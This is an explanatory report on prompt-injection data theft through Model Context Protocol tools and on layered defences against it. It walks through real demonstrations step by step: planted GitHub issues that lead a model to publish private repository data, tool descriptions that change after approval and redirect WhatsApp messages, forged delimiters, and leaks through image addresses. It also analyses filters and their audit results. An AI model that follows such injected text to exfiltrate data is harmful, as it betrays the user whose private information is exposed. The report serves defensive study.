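# Layered defences against prompt-injection data theft in Model Context Protocol deployments

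## MCP, prompt injection and data exfiltration

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. It appeared in late 2024 to address what Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, call the M × N integration problem, in which developers had to write a separate connector for every pairing of M models and N data sources. With a shared protocol, each application and data source needs to support only one interface. Programmers adopted it quickly. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers announced the current version on 28 July, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build on MCP. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion total downloads. These counts include automated builds, so they only loosely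 indicate how much software uses the protocol and don't show how many people use it.

These connections can also expose private data to theft. An attacker who can get text in front of the model, for instance by emailing the user, can sometimes make the model read private data and send it out, using only tools the user has switched on. The attack needs only ordinary protocol traffic, not a password or a bug in the server's code, so that traffic is the place to start.

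### One request, from question to answer

The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to the host, either on the user's machine or over the internet. The host runs a separate client to handle the connection to each server, and the model never connects to a server directly. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns the full conversation and permission decisions to the host, and limits each server to the information its task needs.

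Suppose a user has connected a weather server to a chat assistant and asks whether to take an umbrella in Lisbon.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a tool description in plain language, and a schema of the arguments it accepts. Here there is one tool, `get_weather`, which accepts a location.
2. The host puts the tool description into the model's context, the text from which the model works, along with the user's question. As Anthropic's *Define tools* documents for the Claude models, the company's interface builds a system prompt (the opening text that sets the model's task) out of the tool definitions and whatever system prompt the developer has supplied.
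3. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The host may show it to the user for approval. The client then sends it to the server.
4. The server looks up the weather and sends back a tool result, in this case a line of text forecasting rain by noon.
5. The host adds the tool result to the context, and the model, running again on the longer text, answers that the user should take the umbrella.

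The message in step 3, adapted from the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification, looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "Lisbon" }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries metadata with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The arguments need the most attention because the model composes them and can include anything in its context.

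### Where outside text gets in

Even in this small exchange, the model read text from the server twice, first the tool description and then the tool result, and the user wrote neither. A busier session has more entry points for prompt injection.

| Text | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Server instructions | The server's operator | From the start, often in the system prompt |
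| Tool descriptions, including those of each argument | The server's operator | Before any tool call |
| Tool results | The operator, and anyone whose content the tool returns | After each call |
| Tool error messages | The operator, and anyone whose content they repeat | After a failed call |
| Resources (files or records offered for reading) | Whoever wrote the file or record | When the host or user adds them |
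| Prompt templates | The server's operator | When the user picks one |

Server instructions, the least familiar of these, are optional guidance for the model that a server can return when a client queries it through the method defined in the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026). The protocol does not verify the name a server gives itself in the same reply. In an earlier blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2025) explained that a host's developer may choose to place the instructions in the system prompt, and advised against relying on them for anything critical to security or privacy.

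The specification recommends passing error messages to the model so that it can correct failed calls. Tool results can contain images and audio as well as text. They can also contain the same output twice, once as free text and once as structured data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged in August 2026 that a server's developer cannot know which of the two a given client will show the model. A filter that inspects only one version may therefore miss the one the model receives.

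The middle column of the table matters most for security. A weather server's results come from its operator, but an email server's results contain whatever strangers send. Even if its operator is honest, an email server can therefore put an attacker's text into the context.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore it

The host or the model's interface joins the system prompt, tool descriptions, user's question and tool results into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it. Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. Training teaches the model to give those labels weight, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

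Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that has a fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the field's contents to the database engine separately, so that the engine can never run the contents as a command. A language model has no such separate channel for data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection may therefore never have a similarly complete fix.

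*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured which source several models internally attributed a piece of text to. Style affected this more than the text's label did, so a command in a web page that sounded like a user registered much as a user's words would. When the researchers planted forged passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with near-zero baselines. Before a model produced the first token of its reply, the measured degree of confusion already predicted whether an attack would work. If this account is right, better labels alone will not remove the weakness, because an attacker controls how the text sounds.

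### Prompt injection, exfiltration and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. The attacker can type the text to the model, which is direct injection, or place it in content that the model reads on a user's behalf, which is indirect injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and code-completion tools. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Placing the text in a tool's description or other metadata is called tool poisoning.

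Indirect prompt injection matters more for data theft than direct injection, because a user who attacks their own assistant mostly reaches data they could already see. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may have no access to the host.

Exfiltration is the theft itself, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any web request can exfiltrate data, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks, because the address can contain the stolen text. Data can therefore leak even without a tool designed to send it.

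Security engineers call a model in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a company's shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. The cause, according to Hardy, was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to keep them apart.

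A model with tools closely fits the description. It acts with the user's access to mail, files and accounts, and it takes direction from whatever text is in its context. It differs from Hardy's compiler in a way that favours the attacker. Hardy could repair the compiler by replacing file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant the right to use it, so that each write used the correct authority. That repair works for a program that can be made to specify whose authority it is using. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a deceived model can do instead of counting on it not to be deceived.

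### Why the risk belongs to the session

An attacker can steal data through an agent (a model that calls tools in pursuit of a task) when the agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating externally. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a channel for sending the data out.

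Suppose a user's assistant has an email server that can search the inbox but not send messages. This server meets two of the three conditions for data theft, because the inbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. The user then adds a second server that fetches web pages. It meets the third condition, because the model can put private text in the web address it requests. Together, the two servers give an attacker everything needed to steal the messages, even though the email server has not changed and the web server has no private data of its own.

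The check therefore has to cover all the tools in a session together, where a session is one conversation in one host with every tool available in it. If the tools between them supply all three capabilities, the session is exposed. The host's built-in tools count too, as does any untrusted document that the user pastes in. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reached the same view in a post on tool annotations, the labels servers use to describe their tools' behaviour. They call the risk profile "a property of the session, not of any single server" and cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a local tool for running code. The code-running tool caused most of the damage, and it would have been just as dangerous if it had been built into the host.

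A single server can also provide all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that expose what it had read. Inspecting servers one at a time catches only this case. In the email example, neither developer could have seen the problem, because the architecture deliberately prevents each server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers. This isolation doesn't apply to the model, which can copy text from one server's result into another server's arguments. The whole combination is visible at the host.

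Willison advises people who mix tools to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. This is safe, but it rules out useful tools. For example, an email tool that can both read and send messages has all three capabilities on its own.

### What the protocol leaves to others

MCP used to have protocol-level sessions. A client and a server began with a handshake, and over HTTP the server could issue an identifier for the client to include in later requests. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the identifier, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so any running copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to keep state between calls returns a handle for the model to pass back. The maintainers made the change for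 reliability and scale. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, schedules the next release for 30 March 2027.

The effect on defences is mixed. Requests over HTTP must now show the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway (a program between hosts and MCP servers that inspects, permits or blocks requests) can act on them without opening the message body. But the protocol no longer supplies a session identifier to link a tool call with what the model read earlier, so any control that depends on history has to keep its own record. The old identifier would have been of limited use anyway, because it covered one client and one server, and the trifecta often spans several servers.

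The new version also tightened the rules on authorization, which govern who may connect to a server, but the rules on what a model may do once connected remain largely advice. The Model Context Protocol overview states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and it leaves consent screens, access controls and data protection to implementers. In these documents "must" is binding only in capital letters, and the principle that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool is in lower case. In the security list for tools, servers MUST validate inputs and sanitise outputs, while clients, on the host's side, only SHOULD ask for confirmation and check results before the model reads them. The strictest duties in that list therefore fall on the servers, which cannot see the combination of tools.

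### Three stages at which a control can act

Implementers can intervene at three points along the path of the weather request:

- At the input stage, text is about to reach the model. Example: a scanner checks each tool result for hidden instructions before the host adds it to the context.
- At the invocation stage, a tool call is about to run. Example: the host shows the user the tool's name and arguments and waits for approval.
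- At the egress stage, data is about to leave. Example: a network rule blocks connections to any address outside an approved list.

In the umbrella example, text from the server passes through the input stage twice, first as the tool description and then as the tool result. The single tool call passes through the invocation stage and, if the weather server is on the internet, the egress stage, since the word "Lisbon" leaves the machine. Invocation and egress often coincide in this way, but data can also leave without a tool call. If the model's answer contains an image address and the host loads the image to display it, the host sends a request that controls monitoring only tool calls will miss. The same concern applies to MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers supply interactive panels for the host to display.

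## The argument that no single control is enough

In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs got a model to publish private data from a GitHub account they had prepared for the test. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and its official MCP server lets a model read and change them. The researchers' write-up, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), is detailed enough to work out what information a control at each stage would have had available.

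### The demonstration, step by step

The account owned a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and information about the user. The host was Claude Desktop, a chat application, running Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models. The user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's server with access to both the public and private repositories.

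1. The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman project. An issue is a bug report or suggestion, and anyone on GitHub can file one on a public repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, this one praised the project and proposed a way to make its author better known.
2. The user asked the model to look at the project's open issues. The model called the tool that retrieves them, and the tool result put the attacker's text into the context.
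3. The model followed the text and read the user's private repositories.
4. The model wrote what it had found into a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request gave away the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Suppose the user had been running three simple controls, one for each stage: an input filter, a permission check that compares each tool call with the access the user has granted, and a network filter with a list of approved addresses. The attacker's own step happened on GitHub, out of reach of all three. For the rest, this is what each control would have had in front of it:

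| Step | Input filter | Permission check | Network filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the issues | The attacker's text, worded as a friendly suggestion | A read of a public repository, as the user asked | A connection to GitHub |
| The model reads the private repositories | The user's own files, with nothing hostile in them | A read that the user's access allows | A connection to GitHub |
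| The model opens the pull request | No new text until GitHub's reply | A write that the user's access allows | A connection to GitHub |

Only the input filter received the malicious suggestion, and it had one chance to distinguish it from an ordinary one. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors miss this attack, but it does not name the products or give a detection rate. Nothing in the attack would have triggered the other two controls.

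Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user might have objected to it reading private files to answer a question about a Pacman game. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept this, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, but suspect that many users choose "always allow" and stop checking, though the researchers did not measure how many.

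The attack did not depend on a bug in GitHub's server, so GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server alone. Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces rules on agents, recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the demonstration at the first read of a private repository. It works because it compares a call with earlier calls, which none of the three simple controls does.

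### The argument in premises

The case for layered defences generalises from this example. It has three premises:

1. Some injected text will get past the filters and steer the model.
2. Each tool call that results can fall within permissions the user has already granted.
3. The data can leave through a channel that the work requires.

If all three hold, a control that acts at only one stage must either let some leaks through or block some legitimate work.

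Suppose the owner of the Pacman game had asked the model to add a page about the author, drawing on the author's other projects. The model would have read the same private repositories and opened much the same pull request as in the attack. The calls do not record who asked for the page, so a control that inspects only the calls has to allow both cases or block both.

At the input stage, the origin of the text is still known, but the attacker's text can closely resemble the text the agent is supposed to act on. A bug report, for example, is a request for somebody to do something. The Hacker News commenter mcv, quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), thinks the cure for SQL injection does not carry over to agents because "the user input is intended as instruction". This fits an agent meant to answer or fix issues, but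 is an overstatement for one that only summarises them.

The premise that some text will steer the model is a prediction about models and filters, and better ones could make it less true. The premises about permissions and channels concern only what can happen, and whether they hold for a deployment depends on what the user wants done. The conclusion applies only to deployments where they hold.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) makes a similar case against relying on conventional security measures. Checking that input is well formed does not help when a well-formed sentence contains the malicious instruction. Network isolation does little when one agent connects to servers on both sides of the barrier. Logs may not reveal an attack that looks like normal use. All three authors work for companies that sell security or compliance products, but their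 reasoning holds up when checked against the Pacman case.

### Would better models resist the text?

Claude 4 Opus, which is now several generations old, followed what Invariant Labs calls relatively simplistic injections. A later model might well have ignored the malicious issue. How far would that weaken the argument?

The argument depends on how often attacks still succeed and how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Cutting the rate to 0.01% lowers that to about 1%, a large gain for any one user. But filing an issue is free, and an attacker who can file one on each of ten thousand projects is back at 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording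 will probably resist similar ones, which lowers the attacker's chances, but an attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula suggests.

Willison applies the same reasoning to products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. A user with little to lose might accept a product that missed far fewer attacks, but some would still succeed, and the premise requires only that some text gets through.

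The other way to challenge this premise is to keep strangers' text away from the model. GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode to its MCP server in December 2025. For public repositories, it passes on issues, pull requests and comments only from people with push access, the right to change the project's code. With lockdown mode on, the model would never have received the attacker's issue, so its ability to resist injection would not have mattered.

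GitHub's documentation lists the jobs for which users may need to switch lockdown mode off, including sorting incoming issues, planning work from them and detecting spam. An agent cannot do these jobs without reading what strangers write.

Lockdown mode has also had a bug. On servers shared by several users, the software stored the first user's identity and access rights and reused them when deciding whose content to trust for everyone else. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that lockdown mode could therefore pass on text it should have withheld. A user who relied on lockdown mode alone would have had no protection when it failed.

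The same GitHub release began removing invisible characters and hidden markup from issues by default. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories, including one hidden in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but a model reads. The filtering would not have helped the owner of the Pacman game, because that attacker put the instructions in visible text.

### Would narrower permissions remove the opportunity?

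In the Hacker News thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir pointed out that GitHub lets users create an access token, a credential for software acting on their behalf, that covers only one repository. A token limited to the Pacman project would have prevented the theft in the demonstration, because the model would have had nothing private to read even if it had followed every one of the attacker's instructions.

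The US National Security Agency takes a similar view. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) presents the case as an example of users granting blanket access where narrower permissions were needed. The agency attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", which does not fit the demonstration, since GitHub's tools worked as intended and the malicious text came from an issue. But its advice to give each component the least access it needs would still have worked, because a narrow token limits a deceived model as well as a malicious tool.

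Narrow tokens are not enough when a task requires both public and private material. Suppose a company publishes a software library and keeps the product built on it private. It wants an agent to read public bug reports, check whether each one affects the product, and reply. The agent needs to read both repositories, so any token that permits the job also lets the model read private code after a stranger's bug report has influenced it. Limiting each session to one repository would prevent this, but the agent could no longer do the job. Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, which is one reason it prefers rules that software applies during the session.

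Repository permissions also don't cover other secrets that a model may find on a computer where it can run commands. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists configuration files, the keys used to log in to other machines, and workflow logs as places where an injected agent could look for credentials, which it could then hide in a public issue or comment. Anyone relying on narrow permissions has to restrict access to all of these too.

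### Would a closed list of destinations block the exit?

In the Pacman case, the private data came from GitHub and left through GitHub. A network filter could have stopped the theft only by blocking GitHub, which would also have stopped the user from reading the issues. A more precise control could list repositories instead of network addresses and refuse any write to a public one. That would have stopped the leak without affecting a user who only wanted to read issues, but a user who also wanted help fixing the game could not have proposed the fixes.

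The objection is stronger when the data leaves through a channel the task doesn't need. Errico and colleagues describe a support agent that follows instructions in a customer's ticket, collects logs from a company database, and uploads them to the attacker's website. No support task requires that website, so limiting the agent to a list of approved destinations would stop the upload without disrupting support work. The agent could still put the logs in its reply to the customer.

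Vendors have often fixed leaks by closing the outbound channel that attackers used. In October 2025, a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, let attackers extract private code through image addresses. GitHub responded by disabling image display in the chat, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). Users could still use the assistant. Willison lists more than a dozen attacks on commercial products between 2023 and 2025 and notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. These fixes are the best evidence against the premise that the work requires such a channel. As Willison adds, though, they depend on one vendor controlling the whole product, and people who combine MCP servers themselves have no such vendor.

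A control can inspect the data sent through an outbound channel that has to stay open. Since August 2025, GitHub's remote MCP server has scanned tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials, and blocked calls that contain them unless the user chooses to proceed. GitHub (2025) warned at launch that this does not stop leaks of other data. The Pacman pull request disclosed a salary and a plan to move to South America, which do not look like credentials, so the scan would probably have let it through.

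### Which claim the argument supports

A single control can stop this theft. A token without access to private repositories would have done so, as would lockdown mode or a session with no way to publish anything. Each removes one part of the lethal trifecta, and none relies on the model to recognise an attack.

The argument supports a weaker claim, that for an agent whose work needs all three parts, no control at a single stage stops every such theft without giving up something useful. How much is lost varies widely between users. A programmer who works on one public project at a time loses nothing by using a single-repository token, so that one control may be enough against this attack. With the same token, a company that wants public bug reports checked against private code would lose that service entirely.

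The argument's conclusion covers only controls that work from one stage alone, so it doesn't rule out controls that connect the stages. The owner's request and the attacker's can lead to the same pull request, but software could distinguish them if it recorded the source of each instruction and each piece of data on arrival and checked that record before a call ran.

Several controls together may not be enough either. If each inspects only one stage, an attack that combines a polite request, a permitted read and a permitted write can pass all of them.

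### The same pattern in 2026

This happened in GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026. The workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February, let a model respond automatically to events in a repository, such as a new issue. GitHub designed them expecting attackers to try to inject instructions. In GitHub's *Security Architecture*, each layer of protection is supposed to limit the damage when another fails. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall and reaches MCP servers only through a gateway.

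Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow's agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers filed a public issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive and asked, among other questions, for the contents of a private file. The agent fetched the file and published it in a comment. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this, but Levi tried variations and found that adding one ordinary linking word got the request through.

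mcp.directory's *GitLost* traces the leak through the published configuration. The agent read the private file through GitHub's own MCP server, with a read-only token. It could not write to GitHub directly and could only propose a comment, which a separate job would post after a scan for threats. One rule governed which repositories the agent could read, and another governed which actions it could take. Neither checked whether an approved comment contained text from a private repository. The firewall did not help, because the comment left through GitHub. Only the scan was in a position to catch the private text, and it missed it.

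Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the problem themselves by supplying a token with too much access. They have a point, since according to GitHub's documentation, workflows can by default read only their own repository and public ones, and need additional authentication to reach other private repositories. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the condition it is testing, and that some organisations probably use one broad token for convenience. Neither side gives a count, so GitLost shows what can happen after an organisation grants such access, but not how many have done so. The private file in the demonstration held only a line or two of test text.

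GitHub did not respond with a code fix at the time. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing credentials between repositories, and The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added it. Within a week, on 12 July, GitHub merged a related change, *feat* (2026), which lets workflow authors opt out of default protections against moving data from private to public repositories. The product's stricter mode rejects a blanket opt-out. The description of the change does not mention GitLost, so the timing may be a coincidence. But a rule that compares where data came from with where it is going addresses the gap that GitLost exposed, and the opt-out exists because some legitimate workflows need to publish material from private repositories.

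A larger leak in September involved no attacker. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their changes for review, and the agents put the images where anyone could see them. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that they included billing records. There were no malicious instructions for an input filter to remove, and a model immune to prompt injection could have made the same mistake.

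## Screening the text a model reads

MCP gives a model two kinds of outside text, which input controls can handle very differently. Tool descriptions and server instructions normally change only when the operator updates the server, so a person can read and approve them once, and software then only has to check that they haven't changed. Tool results are new with every call and may include text written by strangers. Nobody can approve them in advance, so a control has to screen each one by its content.

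### A description that changed after approval

Tool poisoning can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because its description can contain instructions for how the model should use another server's tools.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent connected to two servers. One was trusted and could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker controlled the other, whose only tool returned a random fact.

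1. When the user installed the attacker's server, its tool had a harmless description, and the user approved it.
2. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description for the same tool. The new text told the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and to include the user's recent chats.
3. When the agent next sent a message, the model followed the new description, and the trusted WhatsApp server delivered the chat history to the attacker.

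Cursor, the code editor in the demonstration, asked the user to confirm the message, but its dialogue appeared to show only a short greeting. The stolen text was further to the right, out of view, and the editor hid the scroll bar. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped either, because the server only supplied text.

Invariant Labs calls this kind of change a rug pull. Some hosts showed users the description at installation but did not report later changes. A server can announce new tool definitions through a standard MCP notification, and kayssel points out in *MCP Security* that this does not trigger a new approval request.

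Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how the same attack could reach a finance team. The team's agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. After an update, the service's tool description contains hidden instructions to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to the agent's request. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the service passes the summary to the attacker. Microsoft reports that such techniques were used against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but gives no count and names no victim.

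Two earlier measurements give a rough idea of how common tool poisoning is and how often it succeeds. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) cites a scan by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly chosen open-source servers. The paper treats this figure as evidence that the problem exists, not as a precise estimate. It also cites MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers, which reported success rates of up to 72.8% across 20 agents using models from 2025 or earlier.

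### Pinning the approved text

Pinning prevents a server from changing its description unnoticed. The security company behind Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) built it into mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between a host and a server. It works as follows:

1. The program blocks a new server completely. The host receives none of its tool descriptions and can call none of its tools.
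2. The user reads the server's instructions, its tool descriptions and the descriptions of each tool's arguments, in a separate window that the model does not control.
3. If the user approves, the program saves a copy of the text.
4. On each later connection, the program compares what the server supplies with the saved copy.
5. If the two match, the text goes through. If a tool is new or its description has changed, the program withholds that tool. If the server instructions have changed, it blocks the whole server.
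6. The user reviews the new text and either approves it, which replaces the saved copy, or leaves it blocked.

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the fourth step would have found a mismatch the second time the attacker's server started, and the model would never have read the poisoned description. The program would only have needed to detect that the text differed, not that it was malicious. Software can make that comparison without error, and clever wording does not help an attacker get past it.

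The current version of MCP has no opening handshake, so a pinning program written for it should make the comparison whenever the client fetches the tool list or the server instructions. Otherwise a server could change its text partway through a session.

The user also has to see everything the model will read. Text can contain zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, or control codes that make a terminal hide part of a line. Trail of Bits' program replaces the character that starts such a code with the visible letters "ESC" during the review.

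### What pinning misses

Pinning only prevents later changes, so it doesn't protect against a description that is malicious from the start unless the user spots the problem during the first review. Microsoft recommends reviewing descriptions as strictly as system prompts and looking for commands in what should be documentation.

A server can also turn malicious without changing its description. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for MCP, describes servers that work normally for a set number of calls and then start copying the arguments they receive or returning poisoned results. The description still matches the saved text, because the change is in the server's code. The user cannot inspect that code if the server runs on someone else's computer.

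A company whose MCP server covers a large service may legitimately update its descriptions every time the service changes, and the user must review each update. Trail of Bits warns that users faced with frequent reviews will eventually stop reading carefully or switch the control off. It suggests that organisations with such servers have security engineers do the reviews instead.

The largest gap is that pinning does not check tool results. Invariant Labs' second WhatsApp experiment used no malicious server. The attacker sent the user an ordinary WhatsApp message containing instructions, the trusted server returned it in a list of chats, and the agent leaked the user's contacts, all without a change to any tool description.

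Many legitimate servers are open to this kind of attack. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 177 tools on 20 widely used servers and confirmed that 95 could pass an attacker's instructions to the model in their results. The study counted a tool as vulnerable if the attacker's text could reach the model in a usable form, whether or not any particular model would follow it, so the figure doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

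### Ways to mark and filter tool results

The simplest measure is for the host to put a delimiter, a distinctive string of characters, before and after each tool result and use the system prompt to instruct the model to treat everything in between as data. An attacker who knows the delimiter can forge the closing one and write instructions after it. Invariant Labs did something similar in the second experiment. When its original wording failed, it made the message imitate the end of a record in the list of chats, so that the instructions that followed seemed to be outside the message.

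A host can prevent this by picking a new random delimiter for every result, since the attacker has to write the text before the delimiter exists. But a delimiter is only another label, and Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that a convincing command could work even between intact delimiters.

A filter is meant to remove malicious text before the model reads it. CASCADE, an MCP filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed and later audited, uses all three common designs.

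A rule filter looks for known phrases and patterns. CASCADE's standalone version first undoes common disguises, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones or text encoded in Base64, and then checks 93 patterns. This takes less than a millisecond. The filter misses attacks that avoid the expected phrases, so the polite suggestion in the Pacman issue might well have passed.

An embedding classifier compares meanings instead of phrases. It converts a text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar numbers, and measures how close the list is to those of known examples. CASCADE uses 384 numbers per text and 565 reference texts, some malicious and some harmless. This method can catch a reworded attack, but it can also mistake harmless text for one. CASCADE flagged several harmless texts, including questions about how to repair a cracked pipe and which introductory book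 on machine learning to buy.

The third design uses a second language model to judge the text. This judge can follow a longer argument than either of the other filters, but it is slower, and an attacker can try to manipulate it with the same text used against the model it protects.

The judge also needs access to what the user asked for, because a request to look up a file may be an attack in one conversation and the user's actual task in another. Trail of Bits' program can pass each tool result to a filter of the user's choice, but it sits between the host and a server, so it does not have access to the full conversation. A check that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's goal has to run inside the host.

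In Trail of Bits' design, the program quarantines a flagged result and sends the model an error message instead. The user can then read the result in a separate program and release it if the alert was false. This protects the model while the user decides, but the user has to review every false alarm.

### What the CASCADE audit found

In August 2026, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, about 70% of them malicious, and examined the record of every decision. The full pipeline could allow a text, deny it or refer it to a person, so the number of false positives depended on whether referring a harmless text counted as one.

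| Configuration | Malicious texts denied or referred | Harmless texts denied or referred | Harmless texts denied | All texts referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 61.05% | 6.05% | 6.05% | 0% |
| Full pipeline, no judge | 94.77% | 11.70% | 1.51% | 68.5% |
| Full pipeline with judge | 94.77% | 11.70% | 4.73% | 38.6% |

Without the judge, the pipeline has a detection rate of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70% if referrals to a person count as well as denials. If only denials count, the rates fall to 0.80% and 1.51%. The detection rate falls so far because the pipeline denied only 28 of the 3,479 malicious texts and referred almost all the others. Quoting the 94.77% detection rate with the 1.51% false-positive rate would mislead a buyer, because only the first counts referrals.

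Even the 1.51% is a poor measure of CASCADE's ability to recognise attacks. The threshold meant to trigger denials worked only for the first 48 texts, while the software was still calibrating itself. Every later denial came from a component meant to find secrets in outgoing responses, which the software mistakenly applied to the first 100 characters of each incoming text. This component reacted to words such as "password", so it denied a question about how to reset a forgotten password. It caused all 23 denials of harmless texts.

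The judge, a small Llama 3 model running on the same computer, reviewed about a third of the texts and took 2.5 seconds on each. It turned 1,492 referrals into denials, which saved the human reviewers a good deal of work. Of those texts, 1,443 were malicious. The other 49 were harmless, which raised the number of harmless texts denied from 23 to 72. The judge was also inconsistent. The audit found 360 groups of identical texts that had all gone to the judge, and in 23 of those groups its verdicts differed.

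Another rule in the software prevented the judge from clearing any text for the model to read. The judge labelled 90 of the referred texts harmless. Acting on those labels would have spared 57 harmless texts from referral but let 33 malicious ones through.

### How the test texts changed the scores

The scores also depended on how the researchers had built the collection. They made 65.6% of the texts by placing a shorter text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitated the surroundings of a tool call. Four wrappers appeared only around malicious texts, and each contained its own suspicious phrase or code. The fifth was neutral and appeared only around harmless texts.

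A filter could therefore score well by checking only the wrapper and ignoring the text inside. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested a rule that did this, and it caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false positives, beating the 93-pattern rule filter on both measures.

Most of the shorter texts also appeared in the collection without a wrapper, so the researchers could compare the pipeline's decisions on the same text in both forms:

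| Text | Flagged without wrapper | Flagged with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The wrapper made harmless texts look safer and malicious texts look more dangerous. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline caught 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of harmless texts.

Those figures are a better guide to real use, but they may still be too favourable. The developers had tuned CASCADE on the same collection, which contained 73% of the embedding classifier's reference texts word for word. Among unwrapped malicious texts, the pipeline caught 92% of those that were also reference texts and 83% of the rest.

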